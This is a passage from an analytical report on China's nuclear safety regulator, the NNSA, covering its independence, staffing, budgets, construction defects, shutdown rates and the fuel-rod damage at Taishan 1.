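A better answer to the critics is that the NNSA is separate from the agencies that promote nuclear power. Neither the National Energy Administration nor the CAEA can give it orders. Both IAEA teams accepted this arrangement, which avoids the main structural fault of Japan's old system. Other countries do not keep politics out of regulation entirely either. American nuclear commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one in June 2025.

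### Refusals and penalties

Under the 2017 law, the NNSA can fine a company up to 5 million yuan for building a nuclear facility or doing related work without permission, according to *Nuclear agencies could face big fines* (Cao, 2017). Companies that ignore its warnings risk a suspension or shutdown. The fine is small for this industry. At about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt reactor sells nearly 10 million yuan of electricity a day, so the maximum fine equals about twelve hours of sales. An order to stop work or shut down a reactor would cost far more, so it is the more serious threat.

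There is good evidence that the NNSA can criticise powerful companies in public. In June 2012 it published the results of a nine-month inspection of China's nuclear facilities. According to Lam and colleagues, the inspectors found that Qinshan's flood defences might not withstand an extreme storm surge at the highest tides. Daya Bay and Tianwan had no sound plan for an emergency at several reactors at once, and the oldest part of Qinshan had no guidelines for managing a severe accident. The NNSA judged the overall risk to be under control, but set three deadlines for improvements: the end of 2012, the end of 2013 and 2015. These plants belonged to the country's two largest nuclear companies. However, the cabinet had ordered the inspection after Fukushima, so the NNSA was not acting against its superiors' wishes.

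Cases in which the NNSA refused a reactor licence outright are hard to find. A strict regulator might also refuse few licences, because it can keep asking questions until the company changes its design or withdraws. The NNSA's long review of the first CAP1400 fits this approach, but could equally reflect the difficulty of assessing a new design. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see what the NNSA asked for during a review and what the company changed in response.

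### The freeze of 2011 and the hold on inland plants

The strongest checks on China's nuclear expansion have come from the State Council, the country's cabinet. On 16 March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, it froze approvals and ordered inspections of every plant in operation or under construction. Existing reactors kept running during the freeze. The State Council lifted the freeze the next year, after approving a new safety plan, but it required new reactors to meet "third-generation" safety standards and barred inland plants from going ahead before the end of 2015.

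Third-generation reactors have more backup systems than older designs and can cope better with a melting core, so the NNSA's limits on core damage and large releases of radioactivity are ten times stricter for new reactors than for existing ones. Lam and colleagues give the new limits as less than one case of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years and less than one large release per million reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Engineers calculate these risks by estimating how often pumps, valves and other equipment might fail, because real accidents are too rare to measure the risks directly.

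The stricter limit ruled out some designs that China had been building in large numbers. The CPR-1000, a Chinese reactor based on a French second-generation design, had an estimated core damage risk of about 1.3 in 100,000 reactor-years, just over the new limit. The companies could still build upgraded versions of such designs, and work on one, Hongyanhe 5, began in March 2015. Lam and colleagues expected improved second-generation reactors to dominate the market, but the companies turned mainly to third-generation designs, above all the Chinese Hualong One. The requirement therefore had an effect, even if it was looser at first than it sounded.

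The hold on inland plants lasted much longer than its original term. Companies had prepared sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi provinces for six AP1000 reactors, an American third-generation design. Opponents feared that an accident would contaminate rivers that supply drinking water to millions, and that droughts could leave the plants short of cooling water. The six reactors were still waiting for approval around 2020, when Lam and colleagues wrote. All of China's operating nuclear power plants are on the coast.

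These decisions weaken the argument that growth targets override everything else, because they show that China's leaders have been willing to miss a target when they feared an accident. Lam and colleagues cite plans for 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 and 150 by 2030. China had only about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2020, and its current target for 2030 is about 110. The freeze contributed to the shortfall, as did delays with new designs and slower growth in electricity demand.

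Cautious leaders cannot replace an independent regulator, though. The cabinet can slow the whole programme, but it won't learn of a bad weld or a leaking fuel rod unless someone reports it. It acted in 2011 because of a highly visible disaster abroad, and it alone decided when the danger had passed. An independent regulator is supposed to act on much smaller signs of trouble at a single plant, even when stopping work is inconvenient.

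Leaders who fear an accident may nevertheless make the regulator stronger. The NNSA gained staff, money and two new departments after Fukushima, and its warnings carry more weight when the cabinet is worried. But the cabinet can also withdraw this support, and the NNSA has not yet been tested under leaders who are less worried about an accident and more worried about electricity shortages.

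## Does the regulator have enough staff and expertise?

The NNSA probably has too few people for the number of reactors it now regulates. Its staff doubled between 2010 and 2016 but has hardly grown since, while the number of reactors running or under construction has risen by about 80 percent. Its technical ability has improved, but specialists at its support organisation have complained that they lack the money to make full use of their new laboratories.

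### Staff per reactor

The NNSA's headquarters writes rules and decides on licences, its six regional offices inspect the plants, and the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center reviews companies' safety analyses. The figures below for 2010 and 2016 come from the IAEA review teams. The latest staff figures come from China's *Sixth National Report for the Joint Convention* (2024), submitted under the treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste. The latest reactor count is the sum of the 62 operating licences and 39 construction licences reported in GMT8 Press' *China is expected to have 70 nuclear power units in operation* (2026).

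| | 2010 | 2016 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 59 | 85 | 82 |
| Six regional offices | 200 | 331 | 433 |
| Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center | 230 | 600 | 558 |
| Total staff | 489 | 1,016 | 1,073 (July 2024) |
| Reactors running or under construction | 37 | 56 | 101 (April 2026) |
| Staff per reactor | 13 | 18 | 11 |

The 2010 ratio is uncertain. In 2016 the IAEA gave lower figures for 2010 than in its earlier report, with 100 people in the regional offices and 162 at the Center, without explaining the difference. It may have counted approved posts in one report and actual staff in the other. On the lower figures, the NNSA had about nine people per reactor in 2010, so today's ratio would be slightly better than 2010's instead of slightly worse. Either way, the ratio has clearly fallen since 2016.

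The latest staff figures are budgeted posts, some of which may be vacant. In 2010 the NNSA was allowed to hire more inspectors than it had managed to recruit. But it may have gained posts since July 2024. Its staff also regulate research reactors, fuel factories, uranium mines and radioactive sources, so fewer than eleven people per reactor work on power plants.

Nearly all the recent growth has been in inspection. The regional offices gained 102 posts between the waste treaty's 2022 review meeting and July 2024. The Center has 42 fewer posts than in 2016, and headquarters has stayed about the same size for a decade. In 2010 the government planned to expand the whole organisation to 1,000 people by 2015 and 2,000 by 2020. It met the first target, but by 2024 it had provided only about half the posts planned for 2020. The Center alone was supposed to have at least 1,000 people by 2020.

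Some of the Center's own staff have warned of a shortage. Wu, Yu and colleagues write in *The Improvement of China's Nuclear Safety Supervision Technical Support Ability* (2022) that the government approved the total of 1,016 staff in 2011, for 37 reactors running or under construction, and had not changed it since. They thought this ratio, 27 people per reactor, had roughly met the need. At the same ratio, today's 101 reactors would require nearly 2,800 people. This somewhat overstates the need, because reactors of the same design can share much of a safety review and one team of inspectors can cover several reactors at a site.

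Wu and colleagues also calculated that the number of staff per reactor had halved, from 30 in 2013 to 15 in 2021, the lowest level in China's history. They did not explain their method. Dividing 1,016 people by the 53 reactors operating in 2021 gives 19, so they must have counted something else. All four worked at the Center, so they knew the workload firsthand but also had an interest in a larger budget. The government added the 102 regional posts around the time they published or soon afterwards.

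### Comparison with the United States and France

The American and French regulators have far more people per reactor than China's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 for 94 operating reactors, or about 30 per reactor. In January 2025 France merged its regulator with the institute that did its technical reviews. The combined authority has around 2,000 staff for 57 reactors, or about 35 each.

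These totals include people the Chinese figure leaves out. The NRC employs its own lawyers, personnel officers and computer staff, while the NNSA shares such services with the rest of the environment ministry. The French total includes many researchers and specialists in medical radiation. The Chinese figure also omits the ministry's radiation monitoring centre, which had 90 approved posts at the end of 2015. However, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Excluding half the NRC's staff would still leave about 15 people per reactor.

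China's reactors also create more work than you would expect from their number alone. More than a third of the 101 are under construction, and during construction regulators must review new safety analyses and inspect a lot of concrete and welding. China has also bought or developed an unusual variety of designs, including French, American, Russian and Canadian ones. Wu and colleagues point out that companies build, test and run each one differently. French inspectors, by contrast, deal with a fairly standard set of pressurised water reactors.

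### Checking a company's calculations

To get a licence, a company must show that its reactor would withstand a list of possible accidents. For a broken pipe in the primary circuit, the company's engineers simulate how fast the water escapes, how soon emergency pumps refill the core and how hot the cladding gets. They then compare the highest cladding temperature with a limit of about 1,200 °C.

A regulator can read this analysis and check that it follows the rules. It can also build its own model of the plant, simulate the same accident with different software and compare the results. This takes much more work, but it can uncover a mistake that a careful reader would miss.

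In 2010 the Center tried to recalculate how every reactor design in China would behave in an accident, but it had not done this for the American AP1000 or the French EPR before the NNSA issued construction licences. The NNSA therefore had no calculation of its own when it let CGN start building Taishan 1, an EPR. It planned to do the work before the operating licence, but had not yet settled on the software. It had no suitable software for gas-cooled, fast or research reactors. The IAEA team also learned that companies were raising the power of some older reactors, in some cases with rather small margins to the safety limits, and urged the NNSA to examine these increases carefully.

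By 2016 the Center had obtained software from the NRC and from the reactor designers Westinghouse and Areva, whose reactor business is now Framatome. According to the IAEA, the Center had done its own calculations for the final safety analysis of the AP1000s at Sanmen and the preliminary analysis of the CAP1400, and was reviewing the Hualong One. It still lacked software for gas-cooled, fast and research reactors.

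The 2016 team understood that the Center used different software from the designer's. But some of the programs the Center had acquired came from the designers. If the Center checked an EPR with Areva's software, it could catch an input error but would probably repeat any error in the software itself.

The Center's growth also made it less dependent on outsiders with ties to the industry. In 2010 it lacked the staff to calculate whether nuclear fuel in factories and storage could start an accidental chain reaction, so it gave that work to the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the main research institute of CNNC, which runs several fuel facilities. Another institute wrote environmental reports for waste site operators while helping the NNSA draft regulations, and there was no formal procedure to prevent a conflict of interest. By 2016 the Center could do the chain-reaction calculations itself,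 and the NNSA had introduced formal conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers.

It is less clear how often the Center does its own calculations. In 2022 Wu and colleagues recommended that the NNSA gradually move from checking compliance with the rules to a broader review that included recalculation and experiments. This suggests that compliance checks were still the usual method six years after the IAEA recorded the Center's new abilities. Both accounts could be true if the Center recalculated the most important parts of some applications and relied on the company's figures for much of the rest.

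Experiments matter because even two independent programs can share a wrong assumption about how water and steam behave. The NNSA now has a research base in Beijing of more than 90,000 square metres, for which the government approved 749 million yuan in 2013. One of its test rigs, about 15 metres high, is a half-height model of the safety systems of a small pressurised water reactor. Researchers use it to study how emergency water enters the core at low pressure and how well water circulates without pumps. The base also has a full simulator of the CPR-1000, but in 2022 it did not yet have one for the Hualong One, by then the main new design.

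Wu and colleagues complained that most of the early funding had gone to land and buildings. Without money to develop the staff's research capabilities, they wrote, the base could not provide complete technical support. Their conclusion describes a working system of testing and research, which is hard to reconcile with the problems they list. The complaint about funding is more informative than this praise because it is more specific.

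### Who makes the decisions

Headquarters would need its own expertise even if the Center were strong. In 2010 the headquarters staff who handled reviews worked mainly as project managers. They assigned each application to the Center or another support organisation, arranged meetings with the company and summarised the results for their superiors. The IAEA team thought the people responsible for decisions needed core technical knowledge of their own, and asked the NNSA to work out what expertise it required.

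The NNSA's response was mostly about staff numbers. It compared its number of staff per plant with the figures for the American, French and South Korean regulators, but its proposal for the whole system did not consider which technical disciplines it needed. The IAEA noticed this in 2016 but still closed the recommendation because the Center had a good process for planning its own recruitment. Each year, the heads of the Center's divisions estimated their future workload and agreed with its director how many specialists each could hire. That process helps the Center but does little to ensure that headquarters can question the Center's advice.

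### Pay and training

In 2010 the nuclear industry paid better than the government and was hiring quickly, so the NNSA struggled to recruit and keep experienced people. It chose to hire and train young graduates. The Center expected about a third of its new staff to come straight from university. The introductory training consisted of two months of initial training and six months at a plant, and some of the Center's experts told the IAEA that it was not very comprehensive.

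Chinese officials told the 2016 team that the pay gap had narrowed because government salaries had risen while some at state nuclear companies had fallen. They also said a single vacancy might attract hundreds of applicants. The team accepted this as evidence that the NNSA could attract talented people, but its report gives no salary figures, and hundreds of applications from graduates would not show that the NNSA could attract an engineer with twenty years' experience running a reactor.

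Inspectors have to meet stricter requirements. Candidates need a college education or its equivalent, and either five years of engineering experience or three in nuclear safety management. They must also pass written and oral exams. According to China's 2016 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the NNSA had certified 325 inspectors by the end of 2015. Between 2013 and 2015, 207 people attended its qualification courses and 124 attended courses for existing inspectors. Some training uses reactor simulators to show inspectors how a plant responds when equipment fails.

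Certified inspectors are still limited in number. In 2010 the IAEA found individual inspections very thorough, but there were too few inspectors to check a large sample of the work at the plants. The NNSA also seldom inspected the many foreign factories making safety equipment for Chinese plants. It relied instead on reports from the plant operators, who were the factories' customers.

### The budget

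The NNSA's budget figures, 11 million yuan in 2010 and 45 million in 2016, are difficult to compare because the IAEA did not say what was included in them. The 2016 figure can't have covered the whole cost of the organisation, because it comes to only about 44,000 yuan for each of its 1,016 people, too little even for their salaries. It may have been a fund for particular regulatory activities.

The People's Republic of China put the regulator's day-to-day budget for 2015 much higher, at 379 million yuan, about twice the 2011 level, and listed a further 530 million for research and new capabilities. Both sets of figures show strong growth after Fukushima, but the rise from 11 million to 45 million, quoted alone, badly understates what China spends on nuclear regulation.

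More recent figures do not show the same growth. China's 2024 report gives the annual central budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation as 264 million yuan for 2020, 201 million for 2021, 199 million for 2022 and 217 million for 2023. The budget therefore fell 18 percent from 2020 to 2023, while the number of operating reactors grew. The 2023 figure is also well below the 379 million yuan for 2015, but the two reports may include different costs, so this is weak evidence of a long-term cut.

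### The shortage discussed in 2025

In 2016 the IAEA closed its recommendation on resources because it judged the NNSA had enough. Nine years later, the next full review included a special discussion of the "shortage of human resources" caused by the surge in operating reactors. Mark Foy, the team's leader, said China would need to recruit and train a significant number of additional regulatory staff in the coming years. The IAEA did not say how many. It also praised the government for supporting the regulator with people and money.

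The NNSA hopes that artificial intelligence will help. The same team commended its "unique advances" in using AI tools for decision-making, safety oversight and knowledge management, and Foy called its use of technology an example for other regulators. Such tools could search thousands of old inspection reports for earlier failures of the same valve. However, the IAEA's announcement does not describe any particular tool or report how much time the tools saved or how many errors they found. Although it is good evidence that experienced regulators were impressed, it gives little indication of how many staff the tools can replace.

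The NNSA was already using simpler digital tools in 2016, when the IAEA praised a program that quickly tested whether a detailed evacuation plan would work, as well as chat groups in which more than a thousand users shared regulatory experience. But AI tools depend on well-organised records, and in 2022 Wu and colleagues reported that the NNSA had not effectively combined its data from past years. A laboratory for nuclear safety data and "intelligent" applications was still only planned. The NNSA may have made rapid progress over the next three years, as AI did. Even so, it would still need staff to visit building sites and judge whether the software's answers are right.

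### The 2026 reorganisation

In October 2026 the environment ministry's recruitment notices for the next civil service exam showed two new departments, one supervising the construction of nuclear power plants and the other their operation. One department had previously handled both. According to Global Times, the ministry's website already listed the operations department. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told the newspaper that the growing number of reactors required more specialised supervision.

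The division makes sense for a country building so many reactors. Construction supervisors need to know about concrete, welding and equipment quality, while operations supervisors deal with maintenance, ageing parts and operating limits. If one department does both, an urgent problem at a running plant can take staff away from construction sites. But splitting the work risks losing knowledge between departments, for example if the people who approved an unusual repair during construction do not tell those who will supervise the reactor for the next sixty years.

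The United States also reorganised its regulator in 2026. The NRC is putting licensing and inspection under the same managers within each of its main areas of work. In China, the regional offices have done most of the inspecting, while headquarters and the Center have handled licence reviews. The recruitment notices alone do not show whether this will change.

It is also unclear from the notices whether the two departments will have more staff in total than the old one had. If the ministry has only divided the existing staff, the change could improve supervision but would do little to relieve the shortage.

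## How safely has the growing fleet been built and run?

China's reactors have run safely so far. No Chinese power reactor is publicly known to have had an event above INES level 1, and abnormal shutdowns seem rarer than in France. Construction has gone less smoothly. Between 2011 and 2024, the NNSA reported at least 200 defects and other problems, some caused by elementary mistakes. Taishan 1 had an unusually troubled first year, well before its fuel damage became public. The fleet's history is too short to show how likely a severe accident is.

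### What the plants report

Most events that Chinese plants report are small. On 28 January 2026, staff at Yangjiang 3, a CGN reactor in Guangdong, drained a steam generator during an overhaul without first cancelling its protection signals. The draining automatically started the pumps that refill the generator in an emergency. According to a Hong Kong government notice, *Yangjiang power plant event reported* (2026), the event was level 0 and the overhaul continued as planned.

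On 30 April 2026, a video inspection found two curled chips of material in one of Taishan 1's steam generators, the larger 3.5 centimetres long. Loose objects like these can wear through a generator's thin tubes. The plant had removed the chips by 2 May and was still tracing their source when Guangdong informed Hong Kong two days later, according to *Taishan power plant event reported* (2026). All three safety barriers were intact.

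Lam and colleagues reviewed the years up to about 2018 and found that every event at a Chinese plant had been level 0 or 1. From 2013 to 2015, the operating plants reported 113 level 0 events, nearly two per reactor per year. News reports sometimes make such events sound worse than they were. Hwang's *Fourth Nuclear Accident Near West Sea* describes a reactor on the Jiangsu coast that stopped in October 2021 because of a faulty part in its manual shutdown circuit. The headline calls this an accident, a word INES reserves for level 4 and above. The plant's three earlier events that year were all level 0.

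Report counts are a poor way to compare nuclear safety between countries, because each regulator decides what plants must report. In 2024, France's regulator, ASN, received 756 reports of significant safety events from 57 reactors, about 13 per reactor. India's regulator, AERB (2025), counted 12 significant events for the same year from about two dozen reactors, about 0.5 per reactor. French reactors are not 25 times as dangerous as Indian ones, even though they had about 25 times as many reports per reactor. Nearly half the French reports concerned breaches, or possible breaches, of a plant's operating rules, and another 19 concerned safety systems that started when they were not needed, as at Yangjiang.

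WANO, the plant operators' association, provides a more uniform measure, an index with a maximum of 100 that combines figures such as unplanned scrams, fuel leaks, workers' radiation doses and the availability of emergency equipment. According to WNTI's *China Country Review* (2025), 33 of 54 Chinese units scored 100 in 2023, and China's average was among the best in the world. CGN said that 86 percent of its WANO indicators reached the "world advanced level" in 2024, according to Huanqiu's *中广核宣布:清洁能源在运装机突破1亿千瓦* (2025).

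These are good results, but the operators supply the data and outsiders can't check it. The index also can't distinguish among the best plants when more than half of them have full marks.

### Shutdowns per reactor-year

The Japanese news agency Kyodo has published two reviews of NNSA documents covering 2011 to 2024. One found about 130 abnormal shutdowns, according to Wong's *Report Exposes 130 Abnormal Shutdowns at China's Nuclear Plants* (2026). IANS's *China's nuclear policy reflects inefficient technocrats and deliberate political choices* (2026) repeats that figure and also reports more than 500 incidents, citing a Nile Post article. Both accounts are second-hand. It is unclear whether Kyodo counted only scrams or also slower shutdowns, and whether it included reactors still being tested.

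A total of 130 means little until it is divided by the time the reactors ran. The table's estimate of that time is the average number of operating reactors in each period multiplied by the length of the period. The counts for mid-2020 and the end of 2021 come from two editions of the IAEA country profile.

| Period | Operating reactors at start and end | Years | Reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011–December 2012 | 13 and 15 | 2 | 28 |
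| January 2013–December 2015 | 15 and 28 | 3 | 65 |
| January 2016–June 2020 | 28 and 47 | 4.5 | 169 |
| July 2020–December 2021 | 47 and 51 | 1.5 | 74 |
| January 2022–December 2024 | 51 and 57 | 3 | 162 |
| Total | | 14 | about 500 |

China's reactors had run for roughly 110 reactor-years before 2011, which would bring the total to about 610 by the end of 2024. An official quoted in Asia News Network's *China tops global ranking of overall nuclear power capacity, report says* put the total at more than 600 in 2025, which supports the estimate.

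The 130 abnormal shutdowns over 500 reactor-years come to about one per reactor every four years. The 500 incidents come to about one per reactor per year.

In France, ASN counted 40 reactor trips (scrams) in 2024, or 0.7 per reactor, nearly three times the Chinese rate. The French figure covers only one year and, as ASN notes, includes the newly started EPR at Flamanville. New reactors tend to trip more often. French reactors also raise and lower their output to follow demand, which gives them more chances to trip. A worldwide average for the same fourteen years would be a better benchmark than France. Still, Kyodo's total does not suggest that Chinese reactors shut down unusually often.

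The Chinese figure could be too low if plants hide events. The South China Morning Post reported that four operators at Yangjiang once broke operating rules and tried to cover it up. But a scram is harder to hide than most mistakes, because the grid suddenly loses about a gigawatt of power.

Companies also have strong reasons to avoid shutdowns. In 2011 CNNC set its plants a goal known as "90-30-00": more than 90 percent of maximum output, 30-day maintenance periods and no unplanned shutdowns. A large reactor that finishes its maintenance one day early can generate another 25 million kilowatt-hours, a manager said in the Global Times article *China's Qinshan nuclear power plant sets new record for safe, stable operation*. Such goals encourage good maintenance, but they can also tempt staff to keep running a reactor that they should shut down.

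CGN reported "zero unplanned shutdowns" at its 28 reactors in 2025, according to *China Is on Track to Being World's Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (Lin, 2026). At the average rate for 2011 to 2024, a fleet of that size would have had about seven. Either CGN's plants have become much more reliable than that average, or the company uses a narrower definition of the term than Kyodo did.

### What the record says about severe accidents

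A scram usually means that the protection system has worked. Pumps then normally carry away the remaining heat while the operators look for the cause. IANS misrepresents this when it says that the incidents of 2011 to 2024 risked "uncontrolled decay heat" and hydrogen explosions.

Even so, frequent scrams are a bad sign. Each one changes temperatures and pressures quickly and requires the cooling systems to work. *Records show long hours of unplanned shutdown caused by 'human factors'* (2021), by the Hong Kong investigative news agency FactWire, cites a 1986 IAEA document that recommends reducing forced shutdowns for this reason.

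The risk of a severe accident depends on how often something goes wrong and how often the safety systems then fail. Suppose a reactor scrams once every four years and its cooling fails after one scram in 10,000. Scrams would then lead to core damage about once in 40,000 reactor-years. If the cooling failed after one scram in 1,000, core damage would occur about once in 4,000 reactor-years, 2.5 times the NNSA's limit for older reactors of once in 10,000 reactor-years. The scram rate would be the same in both cases, so tests of emergency pumps and generators are a better guide to how often the safety systems would fail.

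A scram rate is also weak evidence of how well a reactor would withstand an earthquake or flood. Before 2011, Japan's reactors had some of the lowest scram rates in the world, yet a tsunami could still flood the emergency generators at Fukushima.

No Chinese power reactor has ever melted down, but severe accidents are so rare that 600 reactor-years are too few to measure the risk. If the chance of core damage is *p* per reactor-year, the chance of getting through *N* reactor-years without any is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A fleet at the NNSA's limit for older reactors would have a 94 percent chance of getting through 600 reactor-years without core damage, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 55 percent chance. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, China's record rules out only a core damage risk greater than about one in 200 per reactor-year.

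The difference matters more as the fleet grows. With 100 reactors, a risk of one in 10,000 per reactor-year means a 1 percent chance of core damage somewhere in China each year. At ten times that risk, the chance is nearly 10 percent.

Engineers therefore estimate the risk from the design. Lam and colleagues found that all the published estimates for China's operating reactors were within the NNSA's limits. They count reactor design and safe operation among China's strengths but are more critical of its safety culture and transparency. When engineers make these estimates, they assume that the builders followed the design, with pipes as thick and concrete as strong as specified, but builders at several Chinese plants did not follow it.

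### Defects found during construction

Kyodo's other review, from April 2026, found at least 200 cases of defective construction or other trouble at Chinese plants from 2011 to 2024. Kyodo News' *Over 200 defects, concerns found at Chinese nuclear plants* gives examples from six of the plants.

At Sanmen and Haiyang, the main pipes of the American-designed AP1000 reactors had defects in thickness and curvature. A pipe that is too thin or bent to the wrong shape has a smaller safety margin against the pressure of the water inside. Sanmen was due to start up in 2013 and Haiyang in 2014, but both started up in 2018. The pipes can't explain the whole delay, because the AP1000 also had trouble with its coolant pumps.

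At the Ningde plant in Fujian province, steam generator tubes leaked during water pressure tests between September and November 2011. In these tests, engineers fill the system with high-pressure water to check for leaks before loading fuel. Similar problems later appeared at four other plants. The NNSA wrote that the operators "lacked experience and technical ability" and had wasted a lot of labour and material on investigations and repairs.

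In February 2013, workers at Hongyanhe, in Liaoning province, found that a spare tank for reactor cooling water had deformed. The plant had not followed the blueprint, and the NNSA blamed a "lack of safety awareness". At Fuqing, in Fujian, someone left a foreign object inside a reactor, and in a separate case workers ignored the operating manuals and damaged important equipment. At Taishan, the concrete in one facility was weaker than the standards required.

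A Japanese nuclear expert told Kyodo that some of the problems were "beyond common sense" and could have led to serious accidents if the plants had run without anyone noticing them. But people did notice them; Ningde's leaks, for instance, turned up in a test designed to find leaks while they were still harmless.

Two hundred cases in fourteen years is about fourteen a year. China had 31 reactors under construction in 2014, 11 in mid-2020 and 32 in 2025, so there was roughly one case a year for every one or two reactors under construction. A reactor has thousands of important welds and a great deal of concrete, and no builder gets all of it right. The 200 cases must therefore be only the more notable problems, so the total is weak evidence of the quality of ordinary work.

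The causes are more worrying than the number, because following a blueprint and keeping foreign objects out of a reactor don't require advanced knowledge. The tube leaks at four more plants after Ningde suggest that the industry was slow to learn from its mistakes, although some of those tubes may have left the factory before anyone knew of the problem. The examples that Kyodo dates are from 2011 and 2013, when companies were building many reactors with a young workforce. If most of the 200 cases are from those years, the industry has probably improved since, but it may not have if they are spread evenly.

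Haste may explain some of these cases, but not all of them. Chinese reactors that started up between 2012 and 2021 took six years to build on average, compared with about nine worldwide, according to Johnson and Russo of the US Energy Information Administration. Yet some of the best-known defects were at the slowest projects. Sanmen, Haiyang and Taishan all used designs that had not yet run anywhere. China builds faster mainly by repeating a standard design, which also gives workers a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

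The reports arguably also reflect well on the regulator. Nearly everything in Kyodo's review comes from the NNSA's own documents, in which it bluntly criticised powerful state companies. Kyodo would have found fewer problems if the NNSA had inspected less or not published its findings. Critics who cite these problems as proof that China's industry is uniquely dangerous would need to show that other countries building at this speed have fewer defects and inspect for them just as thoroughly.

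This defence is only partly convincing, and there are probably defects that nobody recorded. Plant workers found Hongyanhe's deformed tank, and routine tests revealed Ningde's leaks. Neither case shows that an NNSA inspector would have found a defect that the company had missed. The IAEA had warned in 2010 that the NNSA had too few inspectors to check a large sample of the work. In 2014, at a review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, other countries told China that inspecting 31 reactors under construction was a challenge.

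On balance, the reports are stronger evidence that the NNSA records and publishes faults than that its own inspectors find them. They also show that the industry made basic mistakes in the early 2010s and caught at least some of them in time. A fuller list giving the date of each defect, who found it and whether the reactor was already running would show whether the NNSA's inspectors make a difference.

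### Taishan 1 before the fuel damage

Taishan 1 was the first EPR to run. Construction began in November 2009 and was supposed to take 46 months, but the reactor did not enter commercial operation until December 2018. FactWire reported several problems during those years. Parts of the top and bottom of the reactor vessel contained too much carbon, which can make steel more likely to crack. In 2017 CGN admitted a "partial defect" in the deaerator, a tank that removes gas from the water for the steam generators, after FactWire revealed that the tank had cracked during tests.

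In December 2017, about four months before the first fuel loading, the NNSA had also asked Taishan to improve its fuelling procedures. It wanted the plant to divide labour more clearly, and to train and authorise staff on the latest technical specifications before they handled any fuel.

The reactor's chain reaction started in June 2018. The NNSA's annual report lists 12 operational events at the reactor by the end of that year. Kyodo's figures suggest an average of about one event per Chinese reactor per year. The NNSA attributed six of the 12 events to equipment, five to human factors and one to management, the last because the plant had not followed its own technical standards.

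Three of the five human errors caused automatic scrams. In one, someone accidentally touched an electrical relay. In the other two, the pressure or the water level in a steam generator rose too high. Taishan 1 had these three scrams from human error alone in less than seven months, while a typical Chinese reactor would take about twelve years to have three abnormal shutdowns.

According to IAEA data that FactWire examined, human factors kept Taishan 1 completely shut down for 428 unplanned hours in 2018, or almost 18 days. Of the 35 other reactors that started in mainland China between 2011 and 2020, FactWire found that only Haiyang 2 (328 hours) and Ningde 3 (264 hours) lost any time this way in their first year.

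Luk Bing-lam, chairman of the Hong Kong Nuclear Society, told FactWire that so many lost hours might reflect a lack of training, because beginners can easily set off an automatic scram. The new design was probably another cause, since no operator had run an EPR before. The second EPR at Taishan, which started a year later, had no full outages from human error in the IAEA data available in late 2021, probably because its staff had learned from the first. But the new design can't be the whole explanation, because Ningde 3 was one of many similar Chinese reactors.

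These figures come from each country's own reports, which the IAEA does not correct. China's figures begin with the first chain reaction, so they include months of testing that other countries leave out. They show that Taishan 1 had a bad start by Chinese standards, but not how it compared with new reactors elsewhere. An early scram is also less alarming than one after years of operation, because test runs are partly meant to expose such problems.

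Taishan 1 shut down automatically again on 21 February 2021 when one of its main coolant pumps stopped. A technician investigating a slightly low voltage on a 10-kilovolt power supply had accidentally caused a short circuit. The mistake resembled the relay accident of 2018, so Taishan's staff had not fully learned from that accident. The NNSA reported the new event on 2 March, rated it level 0 and this time ordered all nuclear power plants to revise their procedures for similar power supplies.

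## What went wrong inside Taishan 1?

Springs that held Taishan 1's fuel rods in place broke, and the loose rods vibrated until their cladding wore through. A design flaw in the EPR's vessel causes uneven water flow, which made this more likely. In June 2021 the NNSA estimated that about five rods were damaged, but the number was probably much higher by the time the reactor shut down that July. Even the highest estimate, about 70, is only 0.1 percent of the rods in the core.

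### How a rod comes to leak

Taishan 1's core holds 241 fuel assemblies, each a bundle of 265 rods. Metal grids at intervals along the bundle keep the rods apart, and small springs in the grids grip each rod to stop it rattling in the fast-moving water. The cladding around each rod is only about 0.6 millimetres thick.

If a spring loses its grip, the rod can rub against the grid until the cladding wears through. A stray piece of wire or a metal chip can also lodge in a grid and wear through the cladding. Some tubes leave the factory with a faulty weld or a flaw in the metal, and corrosion can thin the cladding from outside.

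Several of these things happened at once at Nogent 2, a French reactor that EDF shut down early in 2002 because of leaking fuel. La Gazette Nucléaire, the magazine of a French scientists' group critical of the nuclear industry, quotes the account of the French regulator, ASN. Inspectors found 39 leaking rods in 23 assemblies. Twenty-two of the assemblies were in their third cycle (a cycle is the period between two refuellings), and vibration had worn through the lower ends of their leaking rods. The other assembly was in its first cycle, and ASN blamed its two leaks on a manufacturing defect and a loose object.

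Xenon and krypton form inside the fuel pellets as uranium atoms split. According to *Decoding News From Taishan*, by the French nuclear society Sfen, these gases slowly move from the pellets into the narrow gap beneath the cladding. If the cladding has a hole, some of the gas escapes and dissolves in the cooling water. Iodine and caesium, which evaporate easily, can also escape, but most of the other radioactive material stays in the pellets.

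### What the gas reveals

Nobody can inspect a rod while the reactor is running, so operators estimate the damage by comparing gases in the cooling water that decay at different speeds. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, and xenon-135 has a half-life of 9.1 hours. If the hole is small, the gas lingers inside the rod and most of the xenon-135 decays before it can escape, whereas a large hole lets out nearly all of both gases.

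In a simple model, the share of a gas that escapes before it decays is *e*/(*e* + *d*), where *e* is the rate at which the gas leaks from the rod and *d* is the rate at which it decays. If the hole is so small that gas would take 100 hours on average to escape, about 65 percent of the xenon-133 reaches the water, but only 12 percent of the xenon-135. If the hole is larger and the gas would take one hour on average, the shares are 99 and 93 percent. A large excess of xenon-133 therefore points to small holes.

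Operators then estimate how many rods are leaking by dividing the total amount of gas by the amount they would expect from one leaking rod. This step is less reliable, because a rod at high power releases far more gas than one at low power, and one large hole can look like several small ones. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 rises the longer fuel has been in the core, so it helps operators identify which batch of assemblies is leaking. But the number of leaking rods remains an estimate until someone takes the fuel out and tests it.

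Very little of the gas normally reaches the outside air. A treatment system removes it from the water and holds it, often in tanks or charcoal beds, while it decays. After 40 days, only about half a percent of the xenon-133 is left. Krypton-85 has a half-life of almost eleven years, so it barely decays in that time, and plants eventually release most of it within their permitted limits.

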